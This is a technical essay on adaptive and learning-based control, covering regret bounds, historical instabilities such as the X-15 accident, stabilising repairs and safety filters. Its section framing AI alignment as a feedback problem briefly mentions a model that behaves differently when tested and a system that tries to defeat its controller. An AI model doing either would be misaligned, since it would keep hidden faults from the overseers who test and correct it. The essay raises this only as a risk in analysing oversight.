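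The theorem covers unknown quantities that are added to the state. An unknown b multiplies the input, and in that case ignoring the uncertainty has a price. Suppose a = 1.2 is known, the estimate of b is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the operator only wants the next squared deviation to be small on average. For an input u, its expected value is

(1.2·x + u)² + 0.25·u² + the noise variance,

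which is smallest at u = −0.96·x. Certainty equivalence would give u = −1.2·x. The smaller input is better because a large one does more damage if b turns out to be far from 1.

Annaswamy and Fradkov call this component of Feldbaum's dual control *caution* and the other component *probing*. Probing favours larger inputs because they reveal more about b. An operator who is only cautious can get stuck using small inputs, because they leave b uncertain and that uncertainty keeps the inputs small. Bellman's dynamic programming balances caution and probing exactly, but only for very small problems.

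### The self-tuning regulator

In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) analysed a method that needs much less computation. At each step it estimates the model by least squares and applies the controller that would minimise the output variance if the estimates were right. It does not penalise effort (r = 0), so the rule for the reactor is u = −(â/b̂)·x, which puts the predicted next temperature exactly on target. The method could run on a small process computer of the time.

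Their second theorem states that if the estimates converge, the resulting controller is the one an engineer would have computed from the true parameters. The abstract of *On Self-Tuning Regulators* calls this "somewhat surprising", because the least-squares estimates are biased. The reactor shows how wrong estimates can give the right controller. The model always predicts a deviation of zero. If the true multiplier a − b·k is not zero, part of today's deviation carries over to tomorrow, so the prediction is wrong and least squares adjusts the estimates. They can settle only where a = b·k. The estimates (2.4, 2) are both twice the true values, but they give the correct k = 1.2, which meets this condition.

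A price on effort removes this protection, which is how the reactor with q = r = 1 could run indefinitely on false estimates.

The usual measure of how much an operator loses by having to learn the system is *regret*, the total cost over T steps minus T times the best achievable average cost. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied essentially this quantity for the variance of the state. According to Matni and colleagues, Lai and Robbins proved that it must grow at least in proportion to log T, and Lai later showed that this rate is achievable. The growth is logarithmic because the squared error in the gain after t steps is roughly proportional to 1/t, and so is the extra cost of that step. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T is about log T, or roughly 10 after 10,000 steps.

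### From optimism back to certainty equivalence

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári (2011) extended the study of regret to the linear quadratic regulator, which also penalizes control effort. Their method applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. It keeps a *confidence set* of all pairs (a, b) that are still plausible given the data, picks the pair with the lowest achievable cost, and applies the best controller for that pair.

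They proved that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. But nobody knew an efficient way to find the most favourable pair, since the search is a non-convex optimisation problem. The constant in their bound also grew exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018) took a more cautious approach, *robust synthesis*. Their procedure designs a controller that tolerates any error in the estimates up to a stated size, and adds random noise to the inputs to keep learning. It runs efficiently, but its regret bound grows as T^(2/3) rather than √T. After 10,000 steps, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. Alon Cohen, Tomer Koren and Yishay Mansour then gave the first efficient algorithm with √T regret, in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (2019), by turning the optimistic search into a tractable optimisation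 problem.

In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) showed that a much simpler method was enough. A learner can treat its estimates as correct, provided it adds a little noise to the inputs and reduces the noise at the right rate. They credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that this gives √T regret. Their own contribution was an explicit bound on how much an estimation error worsens performance.

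They proved that the excess cost is proportional to the square of the error, once the error is small enough. The corresponding bound for the robust controller was linear in the error. The relationship is quadratic because the cost varies smoothly with the gain and is lowest at the optimal gain. For the reactor, a gain that is 0.1 too high raises the average cost by about 1.7 per cent, and one that is 0.05 too high raises it by only about 0.4 per cent.

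The size of the estimation error matters for safety, because certainty equivalence needs considerably more accurate estimates than the robust method before its guarantee applies. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate, and they point to experiments by Dean and colleagues that fit this. No single error tolerance works for every system. If a = 1 and b is tiny but positive, an equally tiny error can make the estimate of b zero, leaving an estimated system that no controller can stabilise.

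### The algorithm, step by step

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, analysed a refined version of this method. On the reactor it works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies a backup gain that is known to stabilise the reactor, say k = 0.7. It may be far from optimal.
2. The algorithm divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, it estimates a and b by least squares from the previous epoch's data.
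3. It computes how large the estimation error could plausibly be, and checks whether any error of that size is small enough for the certainty-equivalent controller to be safe.
4. If the check fails, the backup gain stays in charge for the epoch, with noise of variance 1 added to the input to speed up learning.
5. Once the check has passed, the algorithm solves the Riccati equation for the estimates and uses the resulting gain. It confines all later estimates to the region that the check found safe.
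6. It continues to add noise to the input, with a variance proportional to 1/√t, where t is the length of the epoch.

Ten thousand steps contain only about thirteen epochs, so the gain rarely changes. Simchowitz and Foster call the exploration naive because no step requires searching for the most informative experiment.

### Why the noise shrinks like 1/√t

Take the cost of adding noise of variance 1 for one step as the unit. If the variance at step t is 1/√t, the total bill is

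1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T ≤ 2√T,

which follows from comparing the sum with the area under the curve 1/√t, a standard step in regret proofs that Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, also use. At T = 10,000 the bill is roughly 200 units. For the reactor one unit is r + b²·p ≈ 2.95, so exploration costs about 590 in all. If the natural noise w has variance 1, even an operator who knows a and b pays about 19,500 over the same period. Exploration therefore adds 3 per cent, and over a million steps it would add only 0.3 per cent.

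A faster decay would reduce the excess cost from exploration but make the estimates less accurate. Suppose the variance is t^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Exploration then adds about T^(1−α) to the total cost. Only the added noise allows a and b to be estimated separately, so the squared estimation error at step t is about 1/t^(1−α). Since the excess cost from estimation errors is proportional to the squared error, these errors add about T^α in total. The larger of these two terms is smallest when α = 1/2, and both are then √T.

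The same calculation explains the T^(2/3) rate of Dean and colleagues. With their linear bound, errors add about T^((1+α)/2) to the regret, which balances the regret from exploration at α = 1/3. The rate improved because of a sharper analysis of the controller's errors and the slightly smaller amount of noise that this analysis justified.

### When √T is the best possible rate

Simchowitz and Foster disproved a conjecture by Faradonbeh and colleagues that a cleverer method could achieve something like logarithmic regret here. Many simpler learning problems allow logarithmic regret when costs curve upwards, as quadratic costs do, and for some years it was unclear whether the same was true of this problem.

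Two reactors illustrate Simchowitz and Foster's argument. One has a = 1.2 and b = 1, and its optimal gain is about 0.79. The other has a ≈ 1.28 and b = 1.1, and its optimal gain is about 0.82. Under u = −0.79·x, both have a multiplier of about 0.41, so no amount of data from that controller can distinguish them. If a learner settles on 0.79 and has the second reactor, its data will never reveal that the gain is wrong. To find out which reactor it has, it must depart from 0.79, which worsens control if that gain was right. Simchowitz and Foster show that no learner can keep its regret below about √T across all such neighbouring systems.

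The best possible regret is proportional to √(m²·n·T), where m is the number of inputs and n the number of state variables. Doubling the inputs therefore doubles the regret, while doubling the state variables raises it by about 41 per cent. The algorithm above achieves this rate for any *stabilisable* system, one that some linear controller can stabilise. Mania and colleagues had required *controllability*, a stronger condition under which suitable inputs can move the system from any state to any other.

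This is consistent with Lai's log T result because the costs are different. With r = 0, the best gain is a/b, which makes the closed-loop multiplier zero. Any other reactor that behaves identically under this gain also has a multiplier of zero, so its best gain is the same, and the learner loses nothing by being unable to tell the reactors apart. Simchowitz and Foster's formula for the change in the optimal gain contains the closed-loop multiplier as a factor, so the change is zero under a minimum-variance controller. Matni and colleagues report that Anders Rantzer obtained log T regret for this case, a single state variable with a minimum-variance cost, using a simple self-tuning regulator after an initial learning period.

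Regret can also be polylogarithmic when the learner already knows a or b. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, achieved regret of order (log T)² when the learner knows b but not a. The natural noise keeps the temperature moving, which reveals a without the learner adding any noise of its own. They got the same rate when the learner knows a but not b, as long as the optimal gain is not close to zero. If the gain is close to zero, the optimal controller hardly uses the input and so reveals almost nothing about b. They proved that √T regret is then unavoidable, even with one state variable and one input.

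The results below all assume random noise, a known objective and a linear system that doesn't change over time. The regulator results also assume that the learner measures the full state.

| Result | Regret over T steps | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Robbins; Lai | log T, the best possible rate | The cost is the variance of the state, with no price on effort |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári | √T | No known efficient way to run the algorithm |
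| Dean and colleagues | T^(2/3) | A stabilising controller at the start |
| Cohen, Koren and Mansour | √T | A stabilising controller at the start |
| Mania and colleagues | √T | A controllable system and a stabilising controller at the start |
| Simchowitz and Foster | √T, the best possible rate in general | A stabilisable system and a stabilising controller at the start |
| Cassel and colleagues | (log T)² | Either a or b known, with a condition on the gain in the second case, and a stabilising controller at the start |

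The rates describe growth, and constants can matter more over short periods. At T = 10,000, (log T)² is about 85 and √T is 100, so the two are close. At a hundred million steps, they are about 340 and 10,000.

### Did the field come back to its starting point?

A sceptical control engineer could say that machine learning researchers spent eight years simplifying an elaborate method that nobody could run efficiently, and arrived at least squares plus certainty equivalence, which Åström and Wittenmark had analysed in 1973. The fading noise was not new either. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe work by Guo and Chen from 1991 that used diminishing excitation to reach optimal adaptive control of noisy systems. The title of Matni and colleagues' tutorial, which includes the words "back again", describes much the same return to earlier methods.

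This is largely fair as an account of the algorithm, but less so as an account of the theorems. The 1973 result describes the controller if the estimates converge, but doesn't establish whether they will or how much performance is lost in the meantime. Cassel and colleagues discuss the older literature on convergence and explain that its asymptotic results are not enough to bound regret. Mania and colleagues say that deriving the fast rates they obtained had been an open problem since the 1980s.

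The √T lower bound on regret is a stronger argument that this work is not just rediscovery. Cassel and colleagues believed theirs was the first for this problem, and Simchowitz and Foster obtained a different one at about the same time. Control engineers had long known that good control can leave too little informative data to identify the system. The new results put a lower bound on the regret this causes and showed that simple exploration is enough to achieve the √T rate. That was not obvious, because in reinforcement learning with a finite set of states, adding random noise to a greedy policy can take exponentially longer than a more careful strategy. Simchowitz and Foster ask whether the linear quadratic regulator is a fluke in this respect.

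Finite-sample analysis also predates 2011. In 1997 Claude-Nicolas Fiechter published a finite-sample bound for certainty equivalence at a learning theory conference. The proof assumed that the estimated controller would stabilise the real system, which is what an engineer would most want to verify. Mania and colleagues replaced this assumption with a condition on the size of the estimation error.

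Mania and colleagues concede that the pieces they used had existed for some time. They cite a textbook by Åström and Wittenmark for the principle of certainty equivalence, and the 1973 paper for the warning that, without enough exploration, it may never find the true parameters. They also cite Doyle's 1978 paper, which ruled out a safety margin common to all systems with noisy measurements. They explain that this doesn't contradict their own result for such systems, because they bound the error that each particular system can tolerate. Their forty references do not include Simon, Feldbaum, Lai, or Guo and Chen.

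Cassel and colleagues cite Lai's work on identification and several papers from the 1980s on how greedy control can settle on false estimates. Simchowitz and Foster write that the tension between control and identification was "first described by" earlier authors, but both citations appear as question marks in one online version of the paper, so readers of that version can't look them up.

By the strict definition, the method is mostly borrowed with acknowledgment rather than rediscovered. The closest thing to a rediscovery is the fading noise, for which Mania and colleagues did not credit Guo and Chen. The regret bounds are not rediscoveries, because the earlier results described here do not imply them. The newer work also kept the caveat about wrong estimates.

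### What has to be safe beforehand

Because the upper and lower bounds match, no algorithm can improve on the √T rate under the same assumptions. For a safety engineer, the assumptions are a bigger concern than the rate. The most demanding is that a controller that stabilises the system is available before learning starts.

Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 would stabilise the reactor, but the engineer can only work out this range from a and b, which the algorithm is supposed to learn. Experimenting without a stabilising controller is dangerous. With no control at all, a deviation of one degree grows to about 9,000 degrees in 50 steps, which provide only 50 measurements. The backup controller therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as a physical model, a human operator or an older machine. The theorems show how to improve a system that someone already knows how to run safely. Adaptive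 control theorists have often tackled the harder problem of starting from a loop that may be unstable. Gibson and Acharya were still drawing this contrast in 2025.

The switch away from the backup is a second weak point. For the reactor with q = r = 1, noise of variance 1 and a backup gain of 0.7, the check in Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm would pass only after more than ten billion steps. Proofs of this kind use loose constants, so an engineer would reasonably switch much sooner, but the proof would then no longer cover the controller that is running.

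Most of the guarantees also hold only with high probability, so they place no limit on regret in the remaining cases. Cassel and colleagues note that in the earlier analyses they knew of, the algorithm always had a small chance of failing, with regret that could be exponentially large. They added an abort rule that permanently returns the algorithm to the backup controller if the state or the gain grows beyond a set limit. This keeps the average regret small even when failures are counted, but it depends on having a trustworthy backup.

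Regret can hide danger because it adds up costs regardless of when they occur. The exploration cost of 590 comes from small disturbances spread over 10,000 steps. A single excursion of 24 degrees adds about the same cost, and in a real reactor it might end the experiment.

Some definitions of regret are worse in this respect. Several papers define regret using the long-run average cost of each controller the learner selects, instead of the costs it actually incurs. Cassel and colleagues point out that a learner could then drive the state to extreme values to make the parameters easier to estimate, without significantly increasing its regret.

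## When online learning makes a feedback loop unstable

The regret guarantees for linear systems depend on a trustworthy backup controller and a model with the right structure. Engineers who flew the first adaptive controllers often had neither. Their controllers adjusted themselves as they ran, on machines that differed from the equations, and some made stable machines oscillate. It took about three decades to work out why. Machine learning researchers now use methods similar to most of the fixes, usually for other reasons and without the proofs.

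### The MIT rule

The MIT rule compares an aircraft with a *reference model*, a set of equations for how it ought to respond to the pilot. If e is the difference between the two responses, the rule moves each controller parameter θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ,

which is gradient descent on e²/2 with step size γ. Gibson and Acharya point out that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a pattern classifier in the same way only a year later, so adaptive control and machine learning share an early algorithm.

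A classifier's output changes as soon as its weights do, but a new gain in an autopilot takes time to affect the aircraft's motion. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the rule's instability to this kind of lag. In a simple example, each step subtracts η times the parameter error as it was d steps ago. Without a delay, the error dies out for any positive η below 2. A one-step delay lowers that limit to 1, and a ten-step delay lowers it to about 0.15. Above the limit, the rule keeps correcting an error that has already gone and overshoots by more each time.

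Large commands make this worse. The error e and its gradient both grow in proportion to the pilot's command, so doubling the command has the same effect as quadrupling the adaptation gain γ. An engineer could tune the rule on gentle manoeuvres and then see it fail on a sharp one.

### The X-15 accident

The best-known failure involved a different rule. Of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft built, only the third had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis Honeywell. As Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the controller monitored its own output at around half a cycle per second, where engineers expected instability to appear first. It raised its gains when the oscillation there was small and lowered them when the oscillation passed a threshold, so the aircraft always flew near the highest gain it could tolerate. Pilots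 generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15 above 260,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, arcing in the motor of a wing-tip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes, starting one minute after launch. The aircraft drifted sideways, spun, and came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96, its adaptive flight control system, entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that swung the control surfaces to their stops as fast as they could move. A surface already moving at full speed falls behind its commands, which adds lag to the loop. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, by Dennehy,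 Orr and colleagues (2014), calls it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and its controller in simulation, without using recorded data from the flight. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees in heading, left its planned path near the peak, spun, and ended in a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the pilot's recovery from it. A modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof allows for actuators reaching their limits, completed the same simulated flight. Dydek and colleagues concluded that this controller would have flown all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safely.

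A simulation of one assumed fault cannot support a conclusion that strong. Barshi and colleagues mostly blame untested equipment, a cockpit that did not make the malfunctions clear, and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. They count the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, although they also think its oscillation destroyed the aircraft. In a later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek and colleagues write more cautiously that the interaction between the aircraft and controller "might have led to" the crash.

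### Dynamics that the model leaves out

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had update laws that they could prove stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed how much those proofs depended on the assumption that the engineer knew the plant's structure, including a limit on its complexity, even if not its coefficients. Real machines always have some *unmodelled dynamics*, which are fast behaviours that the equations omit, such as the lag of an actuator.

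In their example, the designer believes that the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to behave like dy/dt = −3y + 3r, where r is the command. Including a feedback term −k·y in the input achieves this when k = 1. The real plant is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

Setting s = iω gives the factor by which the plant multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω. The first fraction is the designer's model, and the second is a short lag that hardly affects slow signals. In the model, a larger k only makes the loop faster, but the real loop becomes unstable at k ≈ 17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second).

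A fixed gain of 1 would be safe, but the adaptive law changes k at the rate γ·e·y. In one simulation, the command was a constant 0.3 plus a sine wave of amplitude 1.85 at 16.1 radians per second, so both e and y contained a sine wave at that frequency. The product of two such waves averages ½·A·B·cos φ, where A and B are their amplitudes and φ is the phase between them. The law keeps adding up this average. At this frequency the plant also delays a wave by half a cycle, inverting it, so the corrections reinforce the error. The simulated system eventually became unstable.

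Even without a command at exactly the worst frequency, a disturbance in the measurement can do similar damage. Suppose the command is zero, γ = 1, and the sensor picks up a mains hum of amplitude 0.1. The plant is too slow to respond to the hum, so the measured y and the measured error both equal the hum, z. The gain k then changes at the rate z², which is never negative and averages 0.005 per second. Starting from 1, k reaches 17 after about 53 minutes, and the plant looks calm until shortly before then. This gradual rise in k is called *parameter drift*. A varied command would counteract it, because a wrong gain would then produce visible errors that pull k back.

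Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Their wider analysis included the self-tuning regulator of Åström and Wittenmark. The paper appeared in a journal in 1985 with a commentary by Åström and an editor's note about the years of discussion it had caused.

### Bursting

Good control can also degrade the estimates it relies on. Suppose the reactor's operator does not penalize control effort and applies the gain â/b̂, which is 1.2 when the estimates equal the true values a = 1.2 and b = 1. Data collected under that gain fit (a, b) = (2.4, 2) or (0.12, 0.1) equally well, so noise and rounding errors can slowly move the estimates from one such pair to another.

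An error of 0.11 added to â does little harm at (1.2, 1), where the gain rises from 1.2 to 1.31. At (0.12, 0.1) the gain rises to 2.3, outside the stable range of 0.2 to 2.2, and deviations start to change sign and grow by 10 per cent at every step. The large swings provide the informative data that had been missing, so the estimates recover and the reactor settles. Then the drift starts again. A test that ends during a quiet period won't reveal this pattern, which control engineers call *bursting*. Brian Anderson analysed it in 1985 as a result of too little excitation.

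### Repairs

The simplest repair is to scale the step by the size of the signal. Suppose the output is θᵀφ, where θ is the unknown parameter vector and φ the measured input vector. Let θ̃ be the error in the estimate of θ, so that the prediction error is e = θ̃ᵀφ. Gradient descent subtracts η·e·φ from the estimate. With a single parameter, this multiplies θ̃ by 1 − η·φ². For an input of 10 and a step size of 0.05 the factor is −4, so after five steps the error is more than a thousand times larger. The *normalised* step size is

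η = α/(m + φᵀφ), with 0 < α < 2 and m > 0.

With α = m = 1, the same input multiplies the error by 1 − 100/101, leaving about 1 per cent of it.

Gibson and Acharya present the proof that this works for inputs of any size, using V = θ̃ᵀθ̃ as the Lyapunov function. One step changes V by

−2η·e² + η²·e²·φᵀφ = −α·[2 − α·φᵀφ/(m + φᵀφ)]·e²/(m + φᵀφ).

The fraction inside the square brackets is less than 1, so the bracket is greater than 2 − α and V never rises. Since V cannot fall below zero, the sum of all future e²/(m + φᵀφ) is finite. If the inputs are bounded, e therefore goes to zero, even if the estimates never reach the true parameters. Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues point out in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) that this amounts to constant regret, whereas the usual analysis of gradient descent gives √T regret.

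This proof assumes that some parameter value fits the data perfectly. With a persistent disturbance the error never vanishes, and the estimates can still drift. Engineers developed three further repairs for this, which we can apply to the sensor hum:

- A *dead zone* stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise. With a threshold just above 0.1, k stays at 1.
- *Projection* keeps the estimate inside a region chosen in advance, such as k ≤ 5. The engineer has to know a safe region.
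- *σ-modification* adds a leak, so that k changes at the rate z² − σ·k. With σ = 0.001, k levels off at about 5 instead of passing 17.

The leak can itself cause instability, because it keeps lowering the gain even when nothing is wrong. The reactor needs a gain above 0.2 to stay stable. If its temperature sits on target and the gain leaks by 1 per cent per step, a gain of 0.7 falls below 0.2 after about 125 steps. The reactor is then unstable until new errors push the gain back up, which is another way bursting can happen. One remedy, *e-modification*, makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so the leak stops when the error reaches zero. Another is to leak towards a gain known to work, such as 0.7, instead of towards zero.

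### The same updates in machine learning

Gaudio and colleagues, most of them control engineers, matched these repairs to methods that machine learning researchers use. Some matches are much closer than others.

| Adaptive control | Machine learning | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| σ-modification | L2 penalty, or weight decay | Exact for gradient descent with a constant step size |
| σ-modification with a non-zero centre | Penalty on distance from the initial weights | Exact in the same case |
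| Projection | Projected gradient descent | Close; some control versions slow the update near the boundary |
| Normalised step | Normalised least mean squares | Exact |
| Normalised step | AdaGrad and Adam | Loose |
| Dead zone | Early stopping | Loose |

An *L2 penalty* adds (σ/2)·θᵀθ to the loss that training minimises, to discourage large weights. Its gradient is σ·θ, which is the same as the leak. Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard published ridge regression, the penalty's standard statistical form, in 1970, and σ-modification followed in 1984. If either field repeated the other here, it was control engineering, though control engineers also proved that the leak keeps a feedback loop bounded.

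The match between the leak and weight decay is less exact when the step size varies. Gaudio and colleagues multiply the leak by the step size, so it behaves like an L2 penalty. Gibson and Acharya keep the leak separate from the step size, as in the form of weight decay that shrinks the weights directly, and apply it only when the estimate leaves a region known to contain the true parameters.

AdaGrad and Adam, two popular ways of setting step sizes for neural networks, divide by the size of past gradients instead of the size of the input. With an input of 10, a base step size of 0.05 and a parameter error of 0.01, AdaGrad's first gradient is 1, so the update is 0.05 and the error becomes −0.04. This raises V sixteenfold, which cannot happen with the normalised step. Early stopping ends training permanently once the loss on held-out data starts to rise, whereas a dead zone lets adaptation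 resume as soon as a large error appears.

In *continual learning*, a model keeps training on new tasks or data, and a common aim is to stop it from forgetting earlier ones. One method penalises the distance between the current weights θ and the initial weights θ₀. Adding (σ/2)·|θ − θ₀|² to the loss changes the gradient descent update to

θ ← θ − η·(∇L + σ·(θ − θ₀)).

For plain gradient descent, this is the same update as σ-modification applied to w = θ − θ₀. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method by James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, uses a separate σ for each weight, with larger values for weights that mattered more to earlier tasks.

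The guarantee carries over less well to feedback loops. If no gradient is larger than G and the steps are small, the penalty keeps the weights within about G/σ of where they started. But in a feedback loop the gradients may grow along with the instability, so the bound G has to be proved. Even bounded weights don't guarantee a stable loop. For example, a reactor gain of 2.3 is unstable, although it is only 1.6 away from the safe starting value of 0.7.

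### Assuming bounded signals or proving it

Gibson and Acharya also see a significant difference in what the two fields assume. In the usual online learning problem, current inputs do not depend on earlier estimates, so researchers can reasonably assume that inputs and gradients are bounded. In adaptive control, the inputs include the plant's state, which a bad estimate can make arbitrarily large, so the engineer has to prove that signals stay bounded rather than assume it.

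Graham Goodwin, Peter Ramadge and Peter Caines found a way to prove it in 1980. The argument is short for a noise-free reactor with the gain â/b̂ and with b̂ kept away from zero. The model always predicts a temperature deviation of zero, so the prediction error is the next deviation, x(t+1). The ratio x(t+1)²/(m + φ(t)ᵀφ(t)) still goes to zero, because that step of the Lyapunov argument did not need bounded inputs. If the deviations grew without limit, x(t+1) would keep setting new records in size. At each record, the input u(t) = x(t+1) − 1.2·x(t) would be at most 2.2 times the record, and φᵀφ at most 5.84 times the record squared. The ratio would then stay near or above 1/5.84, or 0.17, at every large new record, which contradicts its going to zero. The deviations are therefore bounded, so they go to zero.

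Gibson and Acharya could not find a proof of this kind, with guarantees this strong, in the literature on normalised least mean squares that builds on Widrow's work. Researchers in that field used the normalised step but apparently lacked the theorem that makes it useful inside a feedback loop.

Gibson and Acharya see step size as the main difference between the fields. Adaptive control adjusts it to the size of the input, whereas online learning tends to shrink it over time, because it measures performance against the best fixed parameter in hindsight. A step size proportional to 1/√t is a thousand times smaller after a million rounds, so if the plant changes then, the learner will adapt very slowly. A normalised step does not shrink on a schedule like this and stays responsive.

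Some machine learning researchers did address stability directly. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, cite several stability proofs from control theory and explain why testing cannot replace them. Showing convincingly that 100 aircraft can fly safely for 10,000 hours would take a million hours of flight tests. They also show that it isn't enough to check each new controller separately. In their example, either of two controllers would make deviations die out if used alone, but alternating between them multiplies a deviation by about 100 every two steps. This needs at least two state variables, so it cannot happen in the reactor. Their algorithm accepts a new gain only if the combined effect of the most recent steps would still shrink deviations. They prove that the state then stays bounded for any learning method and any bounded disturbance, if the system is linear,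 the check uses its true dynamics and the first controller is stable.

### An adaptive controller under a learned policy

In a 2026 experiment, Vernade and colleagues divided the work between the two fields. They trained a neural network policy to make a simulated two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, run as fast as possible. They used *actor-critic* learning, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Without further training, the policy slowed sharply because its torques no longer suited the joints.

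In the combined version, the policy chooses desired joint angles and a simple low-level controller turns them into torques. With fixed gains, this version did only slightly better after the change. The researchers then fitted a reference model to data from before the change and used an adaptive law to adjust the low-level controller to restore the original joint behaviour. The robot ran well again without any retraining of the policy.

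Vernade and colleagues lost the theoretical guarantees when they moved from a linear system to this robot. Contact with the ground is so nonlinear that the usual tracking error became uninformative, so they replaced it with a one-step prediction error, which they acknowledge the guarantees don't cover. They also needed a step size of 10⁻⁷ to avoid instability, limited the range of a gain, and adapted only the gain that the change in damping called for. In a real machine, the engineer may not know in advance which gain that is. The experiment shows that the combination can work for one kind of change in simulation, but not whether it beats continued training of the policy, an alternative they mention but did not test.

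### Alignment as a feedback problem

An argument from 2025 applies the same thinking to AI *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If a system keeps learning after release or helps to design its own successors, small changes to its goals could accumulate, so even very precise initial training might not be enough. According to this argument, developers should keep measuring and correcting the system's goals, much as a spacecraft corrects its course on the way to Mars. Behavioural tests and tools for inspecting the network would serve as sensors, and corrections would include further training. Feedback can work despite an imperfect start and a crude model of the system, and the controller can be much simpler than the system it controls.

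I find the first half of this argument more convincing than the reassurance that follows, because each condition the reassurance depends on has failed in adaptive control. A crude model was good enough for Rohrs's plant until the adaptive law raised the gain so high that the omitted lag mattered. The simple example with the MIT rule showed that delay is also dangerous. The proposed remedy is to pause learning after each round for tests and corrections, which would work if developers are willing to pause and the tests catch the problem.

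Measurement is probably the hardest part. Feedback reduces the measured error, so if a reactor's thermometer reads three degrees low, a perfect controller will hold the reactor three degrees too hot. Similarly, correcting a model until it passes every test removes only the faults that the tests can detect, and a model that behaves differently when tested could keep the others. There is also no agreed measure of how far a system's goals are from the intended ones, so we can't yet build a Lyapunov function. The standard theory also assumes that the plant does not try to defeat its controller. The argument partly relies on this assumption, since it requires a system that is already mostly aligned at the start.

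Even without a proof, the older fixes from control theory suggest practical rules for such a loop. Developers could limit how much a model changes in each round, keep a trusted earlier version to pull it back towards, and avoid retraining on differences smaller than the noise in their tests. They should also keep varying the tests when everything looks calm, because the loop may still be drifting.

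## Overriding unsafe actions

A *safety filter* checks each of a controller's actions before it takes effect and replaces any that would take the system out of a set of states known to be safe. Unlike the repairs from adaptive control, it doesn't change how the controller learns. Control engineers and computer scientists have worked on such filters since the 1980s, and machine learning researchers now apply them to robots, game-playing programs and language models.

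### States from which safety can still be maintained

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 6 metres per time step. In each step, it can reduce its speed by at most 2, and it then moves at the new speed. Under full braking it travels 4 metres, then 2, then stops, so it needs 6 metres. If the wall is 5 metres away, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. A filter that checked only one step ahead would not detect the problem, because braking leaves a gap of 1 metre after the next step.

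The filter therefore needs the set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The computation starts with every state in which the car has not passed the wall, and removes those from which every action leads outside the set. It repeats this with the smaller set until nothing changes. The first pass removes the state with speed 4 and gap 1, because even full braking takes the car a metre too far. The second pass removes speed 6 and gap 5, because even the best action leads to the state just removed. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin called the remaining set the *viability kernel*. The filter allows any action that keeps the car inside it.

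*Reachability analysis* also computes how much room is left. Let V(x) be the smallest gap the car will ever have if it does its best from state x onwards. Writing x′ for the next state,

V(x) = max over u of min{ gap(x′), V(x′) }.

This formula is Bellman's dynamic programming with the worst moment in place of the sum of costs. A state is safe if V is not negative. At speed 6, V is 4 for a gap of 10 metres and −1 for a gap of 5 metres, so only the first state is safe. In continuous time the formula becomes a partial differential equation, and engineers call the method Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

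Classical versions assume a low-dimensional state, known dynamics and a hand-specified failure set, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out. The state must be low-dimensional because the usual computation stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

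*Control barrier functions* avoid the grid if the engineer can supply a suitable function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For a system dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, every safe state must have some available input u for which

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast the margin h can shrink, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller. On the boundary h cannot shrink at all, so the state cannot leave the safe set. Among the inputs that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed input. In a 2014 paper listed in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied such a filter to adaptive cruise control.

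Take a slow robot that can stop at once, with an obstacle 10 metres ahead. Let h be the gap, and let the rule allow it to shrink by at most 20 per cent per step:

h(t+1) ≥ 0.8·h(t).

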